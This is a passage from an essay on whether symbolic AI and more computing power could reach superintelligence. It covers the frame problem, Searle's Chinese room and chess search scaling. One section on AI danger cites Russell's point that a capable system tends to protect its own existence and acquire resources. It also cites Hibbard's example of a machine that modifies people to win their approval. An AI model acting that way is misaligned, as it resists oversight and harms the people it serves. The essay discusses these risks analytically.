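McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described another obstacle, the frame problem, in 1969. They wanted a program to work out the results of its actions by logic, from statements called axioms. They found that the axioms had to state what each action leaves alone as well as what it changes, and most actions leave almost everything alone.

The monkey puzzle from the General Problem Solver shows how the number of combinations a program must consider grows. Suppose the program tracks the monkey's location, the box's location, whether the monkey is on the box, and what is in the monkey's hand. Pairing each of these four facts with four possible actions gives 16 combinations.

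| Action | Monkey's place | Box's place | Monkey on the box? | Monkey's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | can change | same | same | same |
| MOVE BOX | can change | can change | same | same |
| CLIMB | same | same | can change | same |
| GET BANANAS | same | same | same | can change |

Five entries describe effects. The other eleven each need a "frame axiom" saying that nothing changes, such as "if the box is at place 2 and the monkey walks, the box is still at place 2". Without that axiom, the program can prove that the monkey has reached place 2, but not that the box is still there. So it can't prove that the monkey can now move the box, and the plan fails.

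Adding the colour of the box to the list would require four more frame axioms, since none of the actions changes it. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would have 100,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action affected five facts, 500 of those combinations would be effects and the other 99,500 would require frame axioms.

GPS itself avoided the problem because its operators altered particular parts of a stored description and left the rest as it was. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to get a similar economy in logic, building on work by several others. He wrote one "successor-state axiom" for each fact, covering all the actions together. In general form, for a fact F, an action a and a situation s:

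F is true after a ↔ a makes F true, or (F was true in s and a does not make F false)

For the box, this means that it is at place 2 after an action if and only if the action moved it there, or it was already there and the action did not move it elsewhere. WALK does not move the box, so the axiom implies that the box is still where it was. The monkey program needs four of these axioms to replace its five effect axioms and eleven frame axioms. The household robot needs 1,000, plus a statement of when each action is possible.

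Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of his paper. The "sometimes" matters because the method assumes that the programmer has listed every way a fact can change. If there is a cup on the box, moving the box also moves the cup, and the programmer must have included that effect. Later researchers found ways to handle many such indirect effects, but they still needed a description of what depends on what.

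Philosophers often use "frame problem" for the broader question of how a thinker knows what is relevant without checking everything it believes. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with an imaginary robot that has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on another irrelevant implication, when the bomb explodes. Reiter's axioms let a program answer questions about the walls with little computation, but do not give it a way to identify which questions are worth asking.

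The logical frame problem is a weak reason to think computing power can't help. The number of frame axioms is roughly the number of actions multiplied by the number of facts, which grows much more slowly than a search tree, and a program could write many of them automatically. Relevance is a more serious obstacle because the number of combinations of beliefs that might matter to a decision grows exponentially.

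### Common sense and perception

Dreyfus thought that common sense was the obstacle AI researchers kept running into. Mitchell uses this to explain why expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed on cases their builders had not anticipated. The specialists who supplied the rules also relied on knowledge they were not conscious of using, so they never mentioned it. She adds that, besides facts, common sense requires the ability to recognise what sort of situation one is in, predict what will happen next and draw analogies with past experience.

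The defenders proposed writing the missing knowledge down, as Cyc set out to do, and the cost of that project became part of the dispute. This would address the complaint about missing facts but not necessarily Mitchell's point about using them, because a program could contain a million true statements and still pick the wrong ones for a given case. She also claimed that nobody knew how to capture such abilities in machines, but she wrote that in 2021, before the chatbots that can now answer many everyday questions of this sort. Those chatbots learned from text, though, so they do not support the case for writing common sense out by hand.

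The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he explained that the parts of the brain used for perception and movement evolved over a billion years, which made us so good at seeing that we find it easy, while deliberate reasoning is recent and only "the thinnest veneer of human thought".

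Lighthill had found the same pattern in robotics. Programs needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with clearly different shapes, and researchers had been discouraged by the difficulty of achieving even the coordination an octopus can learn.

Moravec's observation is a problem especially for symbolic AI, because symbolic programs usually start after perception has finished. GPS, for example, received the statement that the monkey was at place 1 and didn't have to find the monkey in a picture. If much of human competence lies in turning the world into a useful description, then making a program reason faster about ready-made descriptions improves only the smaller part of the job.

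Some intellectual work, such as mathematics, needs little perception, but superintelligence requires breadth. A reasoning program could get its descriptions from a separate vision system. However, the vision systems that work well are learned, so the combined machine would be a hybrid and not a hand-built symbolic system. Moravec himself was an optimist, and argued in 1976 that the existence of natural intelligence should make engineers confident of matching it soon, much as birds had shown that flight was possible.

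### Opposite conclusions about superintelligence

Sceptics argue that we need not worry about superintelligence because narrow AI has failed to broaden. Wilks thought Bostrom's book was closer to science fiction than to an account of technical developments in AI. Larson argues that the successes people cite do not show that superintelligence is approaching. Mitchell objects that the usual disaster stories, in which an AI turns the world's resources into paperclips or eliminates humanity to remove carbon dioxide, require a machine to be superintelligent without any basic common sense. She thinks human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests its parts could be separated this way.

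Bostrom accepts much of the sceptics' account of symbolic AI. He writes in his first chapter that the methods behind the early demonstrations "often proved difficult to extend" to harder or more varied problems. He blames the combinatorial explosion, as Lighthill did, along with poor handling of uncertainty, brittle symbols with no connection to the world, a shortage of data, and slow machines with little memory. So he attributes the failure to more than the symbols themselves, and better hardware could ease some of the problems he lists.

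Bostrom concluded that a general system would need a different design. In his second chapter, he wrote that the capacity to learn would have to be part of its core from the start rather than added later. Katja Grace's 2014 summary of that chapter, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, lists learning, handling uncertainty and concept formation as the probable central features. Bostrom also wanted the system to combine the concepts it acquired into flexible representations for logical reasoning, so he left room for something like symbols. He did not claim that symbolic methods were useless, or prove that a purely symbolic system was impossible.

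Mitchell and Bostrom disagree much less about hand-built AI than about what to expect from the systems that replace it. Both quote the same passage from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that instead of programming an adult mind we should program a child's and educate it. Mitchell takes it as encouragement to study how young children develop common sense, while Bostrom sees an early sketch of how a simple system might reach human-level intelligence by learning.

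Each conclusion needs a further premise. The sceptics have to show that the systems we should be judging are narrow. That assumption was reasonable in 2014, when Bostrom himself wrote that essentially every system in use was narrow, but we can infer little about a language model from Deep Blue's limits. Bostrom has to show that some other route is feasible. Evolution proves that general intelligence is possible, but *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that it is unclear how much we can infer from this about the effort required.

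### What the failures can prove

Systems designed for breadth, such as the General Problem Solver (GPS), are better evidence of whether symbolic systems can generalise than Deep Blue is. Lighthill reported that general problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. Deep Blue failed to generalise, but nobody designed it to, so its failure does not show that no symbolic system can.

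The critics infer from such cases that future attempts will fail too. This inductive argument can be a good one, but its strength depends on how many serious attempts have been made and whether the cause of their failure will persist. Bostrom argues more generally that overconfident predictions in the past do not show that AI is impossible.

A poor record alone does not prove that an approach cannot scale. According to Mitchell, the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on relatively simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. From about 2010 they did scale, thanks to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. A critic who concluded in 1995, after two decades of disappointment, that neural networks would never achieve much would have been wrong, partly because computing power later increased.

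Symbolic programs have run on faster hardware too. Chess programs became much stronger and, as Bostrom notes, chip manufacturers came to use automated theorem provers to check their designs, but none of these programs became general. This is evidence for the practical claim. It would be stronger evidence if more people had kept trying to build broad symbolic systems after funding collapsed in the late 1980s, when much of the field turned to narrower problems or to learning. Even many more failures could not establish the claim in principle, because every symbolic system that has failed ran on a computer of limited speed.

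## Searle's case that no program is a mind, however capable

Most critics of symbolic AI have argued that its abilities will reach a limit, but John Searle's objection to strong AI applies even to a program that never fails at anything. He used it against Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, both of whom had forecast superintelligence. Against Bostrom, he also concluded that superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy us, because they have no desires of their own. Philosophers still dispute his argument about minds, but his conclusion about safety fails even if that argument is sound.

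### Inside the Chinese room

Searle designed the room to match Roger Schank's story program part by part. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read and might not even recognise as Chinese. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they pass him a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape.

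He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script" (in Schank's program, the background knowledge about restaurants), the second a "story", and the third "questions" about the story. They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules he follows in English "the program". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

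The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he knows the English story is about a man and a hamburger, while he knows only which squiggle goes with which in the Chinese one. He is running the entire program for Chinese, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running that program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

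Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Computer programs are purely formal: they manipulate symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about the last election is about that election.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.

It follows that running a program is never enough by itself for having a mind. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Searle supports with the Chinese room.

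Searle accepted that a machine could think. He regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine out of quite different materials, provided it had the brain's power to cause mental states. He denied only that running the right program guarantees consciousness. In an exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, he said explicitly that his result was not that "a computer can't be conscious".

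### Robots, simulated brains and neural networks

One early reply was that the computer needs a body, because putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that he could do the robot's computing from inside the room. Some of the Chinese symbols coming in would come from the camera, and some of those going out would drive the motors, but he would not know this and would still be matching shapes.

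Another reply was that the program could simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined a man using a rule book to open and close valves in a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out at the far end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

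By 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland were arguing that neural networks might succeed where rule-following programs failed. Searle admitted he had devised the room with traditional AI in mind, but he thought the argument worked against networks too. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one part of a network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, which none of them understands. The Churchlands replied that a big enough gym might have mental features that no individual in it has, as a brain does. Searle accepted the possibility but said the computation could not be the reason, since one man working alone could carry it out step by step.

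By this reasoning, a chatbot of 2026 understands no more than Schank's program did, since a patient enough person could do its arithmetic with pencil and paper. Searle's argument therefore doesn't support people who dismiss Deep Blue as mere symbol-shuffling but say modern systems really understand.

The Churchlands also attacked the third premise. They said that someone who shakes a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light is not electromagnetic. Perhaps meaning likewise consists of symbol manipulation, even though we can't see it in the room. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas a symbol, as a symbol, can only bring about the program's next step. He added that he could decide his Chinese symbols stood for chess moves, an onlooker could read them as stock market predictions, and nothing in the symbols would make any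 of these readings the correct one.

This reply is stronger against a program considered as an abstract list of instructions than against a running program, which is a physical process with many effects. A defender of strong AI can say that the organisation of that process is what matters. The disagreement has lasted, and by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

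### The chess room

Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would soon be far more intelligent than people, and that people would eventually move their own minds into them. Searle reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, two years after Deep Blue's victory, and adapted his thought experiment to chess. A man who cannot play chess sits in a room and receives symbols that represent positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside conclude that he is a fine player, though he doesn't know that he is playing chess.

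Searle argued that Deep Blue didn't know it was playing chess, and that its symbols could as easily have stood for dance steps or baseball plays. He said the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers, and that the machine's win mattered no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would matter to human football.

Searle then assumed, for the sake of argument, that everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power was true and that computers would do all Kurzweil expected of them. He could grant this because he distinguished two senses of "intelligent". In the psychological sense, he said, he was more intelligent than his dog, and a chess machine has no intelligence at all. He called the other sense observer-relative because it depends on how people use and interpret the machine. In this sense, he considered it legitimate to call the machine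 more intelligent than Kasparov "because it can produce better results".

Bostrom defines superintelligence by results, so Searle could accept that a machine was superintelligent in the observer-relative sense and still say that it had no mind. He denied that a better simulation of thinking eventually becomes thinking. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, and in his view a simulated brain would not be conscious either. He therefore held that greater computing power takes us "not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

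Searle's argument matters to Kurzweil's forecast that we will move our minds into computers. Someone who plans to give up their body and continue as software needs to know whether the software will be conscious. If Searle is right, that person would die even if the copy talked exactly as they did, because running a program would not be enough to make the copy conscious.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the following month. He complained that Searle had ignored his main thesis, that engineers would learn how to organise computing power by studying the brain in microscopic detail. He wrote that adequate computing power was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of intelligence. Searle retorted that the book contained virtually nothing about how the brain works. Both men denied that computing power was enough, but Kurzweil meant enough to match human abilities,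 while Searle meant enough to be conscious.

Kurzweil also gave a version of the systems reply, the oldest objection to the Chinese room. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding is spread across the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. As he put it, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." Searle replied that the man has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and neither does the whole system. He had made the same point in 1980 by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

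Searle's memorising argument is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that if a process inside someone's head understood Chinese, that person would understand it too. A supporter of the systems reply would deny this. But Searle was right that the reply gives no independent reason to believe that the system understands. It shows at most that the system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

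The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote to the same magazine in support of Kurzweil. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, estimated that a person following rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years for each second of intelligent conversation. He thought the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on paper, and that Searle was looking for it in the wrong place. He suggested that such a pattern can be a mind in its own right, and not just something we choose to describe as one, because a system able to attribute beliefs and feelings can attribute them to itself, whatever outsiders think.

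Searle could reply that attributing a belief is already a mental act, so a program that merely produces the words has not done it. Moravec's position also has a strange consequence. If the right interpretation of a pattern is enough for a mind, then under some immensely complicated interpretation, the moving particles of a rock should contain minds too. Moravec accepted this and said such minds would be beyond our reach, but many people would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

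### From no consciousness to no danger

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Searle wrote that superintelligent computers killing us "all by themselves" are not a real danger, because such machines literally have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks Bostrom describes, quotes the central passages. Searle agreed that people could program robots to kill, and ruled out only machines that set out to destroy us on their own. Levine notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that we can misuse computers as we can misuse fire.

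His reasoning seems to be this:

1. Running a program is not enough to produce consciousness.
2. A superintelligent computer would have nothing else that produced it.
3. So it would have no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. A machine without real motives cannot set out on its own to destroy us.
5. So superintelligent computers are not that kind of danger.

The Chinese room supports only the first premise. The second is a separate claim about what causes consciousness, and Searle acknowledged in 1999 that he could not prove a computer was not conscious, just as he could not prove his chair was not. He thought neurobiology ruled the idea out. He may be right, but this is a judgement about the brain and not a result of the thought experiment.

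The argument about danger depends on the fourth premise. If "set out to destroy us" means acting from a conscious wish to do so, the premise is true more or less by definition, but it doesn't rule out a machine that does the same things without the wish. If it means taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, the premise is much more useful but almost certainly false.

The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* grants Searle his argument but argues that a machine without a mind could still act to wipe out humanity. Searle had admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all of a human brain's outward behaviour. Some people want to wipe out humanity, and a computer that duplicated such a person would form what Häggström calls a "z-desire" (z for zombie), a computational state that has the same effects on behaviour as a desire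 but involves no experience. He also gives the example of ordinary chess software, which adjusts its scoring of positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself. A program may end up strongly inclined to put both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to, and it will move them there whether or not it really wants to.

Hibbard (2014) made the objection more bluntly in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. He thought Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. One of his examples is a machine that acts to gain people's approval and, without any malice, modifies the people to get more of it.

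The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained how a machine could do great harm without any feelings about us. The concern, in a passage MIRI quotes, is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", meaning decisions whose expected outcomes score well on an objective that people have specified. If the objective includes only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the best-scoring plan will often push the others to extremes. An irrigation system that counts only crop yield and pumping costs might drain a river, because its objective gives no value to the water left behind. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, since both help it complete its task. Like Searle, he rejected the Hollywood theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness, which he called "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear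 Supersmart Robots?*

Bostrom had not relied on conscious malice either. He defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and he says in a footnote that, contrary to Searle, a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something), but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI notes that Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

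In his review, Searle returned to Deep Blue and argued that the machine had not literally played or beaten Kasparov, because playing chess requires being conscious of it. Even if we speak that way, Kasparov lost the match. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush us. We would want to know how well it chooses moves, and it would not matter whether it counts as a chess player.

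Searle answered the idea that only behaviour counts in a passage Hibbard quotes. He wrote that for anyone trying to build an artificial brain, the inner processes matter, and if those are wrong the behaviour is irrelevant. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants to create a mind, but it doesn't reassure people affected by the behaviour. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had criticised in the same review, agreed with him that digital systems cannot think or know. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi wrote that the pressing problem was what our environments increasingly enable these systems to achieve. In his printed reply, Searle discussed Floridi's theory of information and did not address this point.

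In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman was more sympathetic but also unconvinced. He accepted that computers have no inner life, but worried that people already behave as if they did. On that view, Searle's argument is a useful warning against letting machines make decisions on the assumption that they understand what they are deciding.

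Searle's argument doesn't bear on whether a superintelligent machine is feasible or whether its objectives would conflict with ours, but these objections don't show that Bostrom was right.

### Understanding and performance

Searle's argument implies that Deep Blue did not understand chess. To conclude from this that symbolic AI cannot become superintelligent requires a further premise, that a system without understanding will eventually perform badly. Searle's thought experiment depends on the opposite assumption, since the man in the room gives perfect answers.

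In his 1999 letter, Kurzweil linked understanding to performance, arguing that a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't really understand human language. If so, either the room understands Chinese or it could never give answers as good as Searle describes. A critic who expects symbolic systems to fail because they lack understanding is therefore closer to Kurzweil on this point than to Searle, and has to show that performance does depend on understanding.

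Searle's argument does not support any of the three claims about scaling, whether about one-task programs, feasible computing power or unlimited computing power. A symbolic search program that outperformed people in every field would be a superintelligence, but by Searle's standard it would still not be a mind. An artificial brain that duplicated the right biological powers might be a mind even if it were no more intelligent than a dog.

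The room does not show that such a program is possible, either. Searle never claimed that anyone could write the rule book, and in his reply to Kurzweil he said he was not suggesting that a man could carry out all the steps. At one step a second, the 50,000 years in Moravec's estimate come to about 1.6 trillion steps, so a computer would need to perform roughly that many every second to hold the conversation at normal speed. Modern graphics chips do more simple calculations per second than that, though each of the man's steps might require many of them. On these figures, the bigger obstacle to building a real Chinese room would be not speed but writing the rules by hand, since Kurzweil expected them to run to billions of pages.

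## What more computing power buys a chess program

Chess is an unusually clear test of how speed can improve a hand-built system, because the rules never change, programs and people can be rated on the same scale, and anyone can run the same program on a faster machine and count how many more games it wins. Researchers have been measuring this effect since the 1970s. The improvement is large and fairly regular, but it is limited to playing chess.

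### How Deep Blue chose a move

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the work at IBM, described the machine in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu traces it to a one-person student project at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and says he knew almost nothing about chess. The version that beat Kasparov in 1997 combined a 30-processor supercomputer with 480 chess chips, nearly twice van Gelder's figure of 256. Each chip could examine at least two million positions a second, but the whole machine usually managed between 100 and 200 million because it could not keep every chip busy.

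The first job is to find the legal moves. Each chip contained a grid of 64 small circuits, one for each square of the chessboard. The circuits worked out the possible moves all at once and then released them one at a time, starting with captures.

To look ahead, Deep Blue used minimax, the standard method for games in which two players take turns and both can see everything. The program follows every line of play to a chosen depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one player), and scores the position at the end of each line. It then works backwards, taking the highest score when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

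In the tree below, White is to move and looks two plies ahead. White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The numbers are scores in pawns from White's point of view.

```
White to move
├── Move A ── scores after Black's replies:  +1   +4   +2
├── Move B ── scores after Black's replies:  −3   +5   +1
└── Move C ── scores after Black's replies:  +2    0   +3
```

If Black replies with the best move, White gets +1 after A, −3 after B and 0 after C. So A is White's best move, even though B would give White +5 if Black blundered. Plain minimax scores all nine final positions to find that move.

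Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program examines the moves from top to bottom and the replies from left to right. Once it has scored the three replies to A, White is sure of +1. The first reply to B scores −3, so B is worth −3 at most, and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores 0, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine.

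The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves and replies. If the reply worth 0 had come first under C, the program would have needed to score only five positions. If it had examined B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine. Deep Blue's chips generated captures first because a capture is often the quickest way to refute a bad move.

The choice of move then depends on the scores from the evaluation function. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual starting values: a knight or bishop is worth 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook about 5, and a queen 8.5 to 10. Programs adjust these values for things like how freely the pieces can move and how well the pawns shelter the king. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of several pieces, and added up their values.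 Campbell, Hoane and Hsu reported that people had chosen and tuned most of these by hand, although the team also tried automatic methods.

A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can badly misjudge a position. If the search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, the program counts the extra pawn and misses that Black can take the queen. Shannon wrote in 1950 that a program should continue through captures and checks until the position is quiet. Deep Blue went much further. It gave a line credit when a player had only one good move, and it searched the line another ply deeper once the line had enough credit. In three minutes it searched about 12 plies on average along every line it could not prune, and it followed forced sequences well beyond that.

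It also used moves worked out before the game. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and tables gave perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces.

### The cost of looking further ahead

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. With b moves per position and a depth of d plies, plain minimax has to score b^d final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering has to score 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. For the small tree, with three moves and two plies, the formulas give nine and five. The next table applies these formulas to a 12-ply search at Deep Blue's top speed of 200 million positions a second. It includes Go, with about 250 moves per position, for comparison.

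| Game | Plain minimax, 12 plies | Alpha-beta at its best, 12 plies | Extra plies from a thousandfold speedup, with best pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.4 × 10^18 positions, 535 years | 3.7 × 10^9 positions, 18 seconds | about 4 |
| Go | 6.0 × 10^28 positions, 9 trillion years | 4.9 × 10^14 positions, 28 days | about 2.5 |

Even with the best possible pruning, searching one more ply in chess takes about six times as much computing, so a computer six times as fast can search only about one ply deeper in the same time. Lighthill blamed this kind of growth, the combinatorial explosion, for AI's disappointments.

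In practice, pruning falls short of its best case. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes, about ten times what a perfectly ordered 12-ply search requires. Some of the extra positions came from extending forced lines, and others from examining moves in the wrong order. Without any pruning, 36 billion positions would have been too few to complete even a seven-ply search.

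Belle, an older machine built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Labs, provides a rough check on the formula. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it searched about 160,000 positions a second in 1981, and Thompson later recalled that it easily searched eight full plies. Deep Blue was up to 1,250 times faster. With best-case pruning, that extra speed should add four plies to Belle's eight, and Deep Blue did search about twelve.

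Lenat and Feigenbaum looked to knowledge to reduce the exponent. Alpha-beta can halve it without using any facts about chess, but only with good move ordering. Ordering moves is one of the tasks where a little knowledge of the game helps enormously.

### Measuring the gain

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated x points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a point. That is about 76% for a 200-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead. Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851.

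Ken Thompson had the idea of making a program play itself with one side searching deeper. In 1982 he tested versions of Belle that searched three to eight plies ahead, matching each against versions one ply apart from it. Over 100 games, 20 per match, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. The following year Condon and Thompson played every version from four to nine plies against every other. Over 300 games the average gain was 217 points per ply, with a hint that it was shrinking at greater depths.

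*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) re-analysed these experiments and several later ones, and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gains reliably. Its formula for the standard error is √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the share of points won and n is the number of games. If the deeper version scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% range runs from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of between 40 and 480 rating points. With 1,000 games, the same score would put the lead between about 170 and 220.

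Heinz therefore had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. Every match had at least 1,050 games. The extra ply still helped, but he found with 95% confidence that the benefit shrank as both sides searched deeper. The side with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

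These experiments vary only the depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) instead compares 31 real chess programs dating from 1957 to 2019. (Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, is not the Thompson who built Belle.) A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and variation in computing power accounted statistically for 88% of the variation in strength. For 104 Go programs, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

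Each tenfold increase in computing adds about 240 points, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds the first 240 points, and the next 240 require 90 more units. Weather forecasting shows a similar pattern. Thompson and colleagues found that the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit for each tenfold increase in computing. They warned that progress in many fields would become hard to afford as improvements in computer chips slowed.

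Thompson and colleagues' estimate of 242 points probably overstates the effect of hardware alone. Later programs had better methods as well as faster machines, so comparing programs attributes some of the methods' gains to computing power. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation by citing experiments in which engineers changed only the computing power. That is reasonable, and the Deep Blue team's own estimate was similar, about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. But it does not follow that computing power was responsible for 88% of the progress.

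Forecasts made in 1990 disagreed about how far these gains would go. Hans Berliner and his colleagues, who had built a rival machine called Hitech, concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. One of his co-authors, Murray Campbell, was by then working with Hsu, whose team projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with much longer extensions, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two forecasts. Deeper search took it much further than Berliner's team expected, but not nearly as far as extending Hsu's graph in a straight line would suggest.

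### Faster machines or better programs?

The 1997 match cannot show how much of Deep Blue's strength came from hardware. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by four points to two in 1996, IBM roughly doubled its speed for the rematch, but the team also redesigned the evaluation function, raising the number of patterns from about 6,400 to 8,000. Separating the two contributions requires varying one while keeping the other fixed.

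*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how well a modern chess program plays with less computing power. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest hand-built chess programs, and slower versions of itself, along with some older programs for calibration. At full speed, Stockfish 8 rated about 3400. It fell to Kasparov's level only when Hippke had cut its computing power by a factor of nearly 1,500, to that of an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. This suggests that with better software, a home computer might have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did.

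Hippke approximated the old machine's speed by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, and never ran the program on a real one. He also gave it a gigabyte of memory, far more than such a computer normally had. Still, only very large errors could close a gap of that size. His figures also imply that each tenfold increase in computing power alone added about 170 points, less than the 242 points in the historical comparison.

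A year later, Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, to estimate how much of the program's progress came from hardware and how much from software. Good home computers had become about eight times faster over those years, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13. He attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and 50 to 70% to better software.

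The range is wide because two measurements of the total gain differ. The two versions were 631 points apart when Stockfish's developers tested them against each other, but 379 apart on a public list that rates many programs together. Self-play exaggerates differences, which is another reason to be careful with the Belle figures. Hippke tested only very fast games. Stockfish 13 scores positions partly with a small learned network, so some of its improvement did not come from hand-written rules.

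Two less controlled comparisons support the same conclusion. Hippke also ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against current Stockfish, and Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games. Regan cites a test in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times faster.

Much of the software gain came from searching fewer positions. Regan explains that with pruning and good move ordering, each extra ply takes about six times as much computation as the last. Later programs brought that factor below two. One technique is to search moves to a reduced depth if they looked poor in a shallower search. Another is to let the losing side make two moves in a row. If that doesn't rescue its position, the program can usually abandon the line. With a factor of two, a thousandfold speedup lets a program search ten plies deeper instead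 of four.

These shortcuts give up alpha-beta's guarantee. A program that uses them may overlook a winning move because it looked bad at first, so each ply it searches is less reliable than one of Deep Blue's. The match results show that the shortcuts add far more playing strength than they lose.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, argued from seventy years of research that the field should rely on general methods that make use of computation, because these win in the end by a large margin. He used Deep Blue to support this argument rather than to show the limits of narrow AI.

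Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computing. Researchers usually plan a project as if the available computing power were fixed. On that assumption, the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task, and this does help for a while. But over a slightly longer period, machines become vastly more powerful. The program with built-in knowledge gains little from the extra power, partly because that knowledge has made it too complicated to benefit. A program with a simpler method that can use any amount of computing power then overtakes it. He identified two such methods, search and learning.

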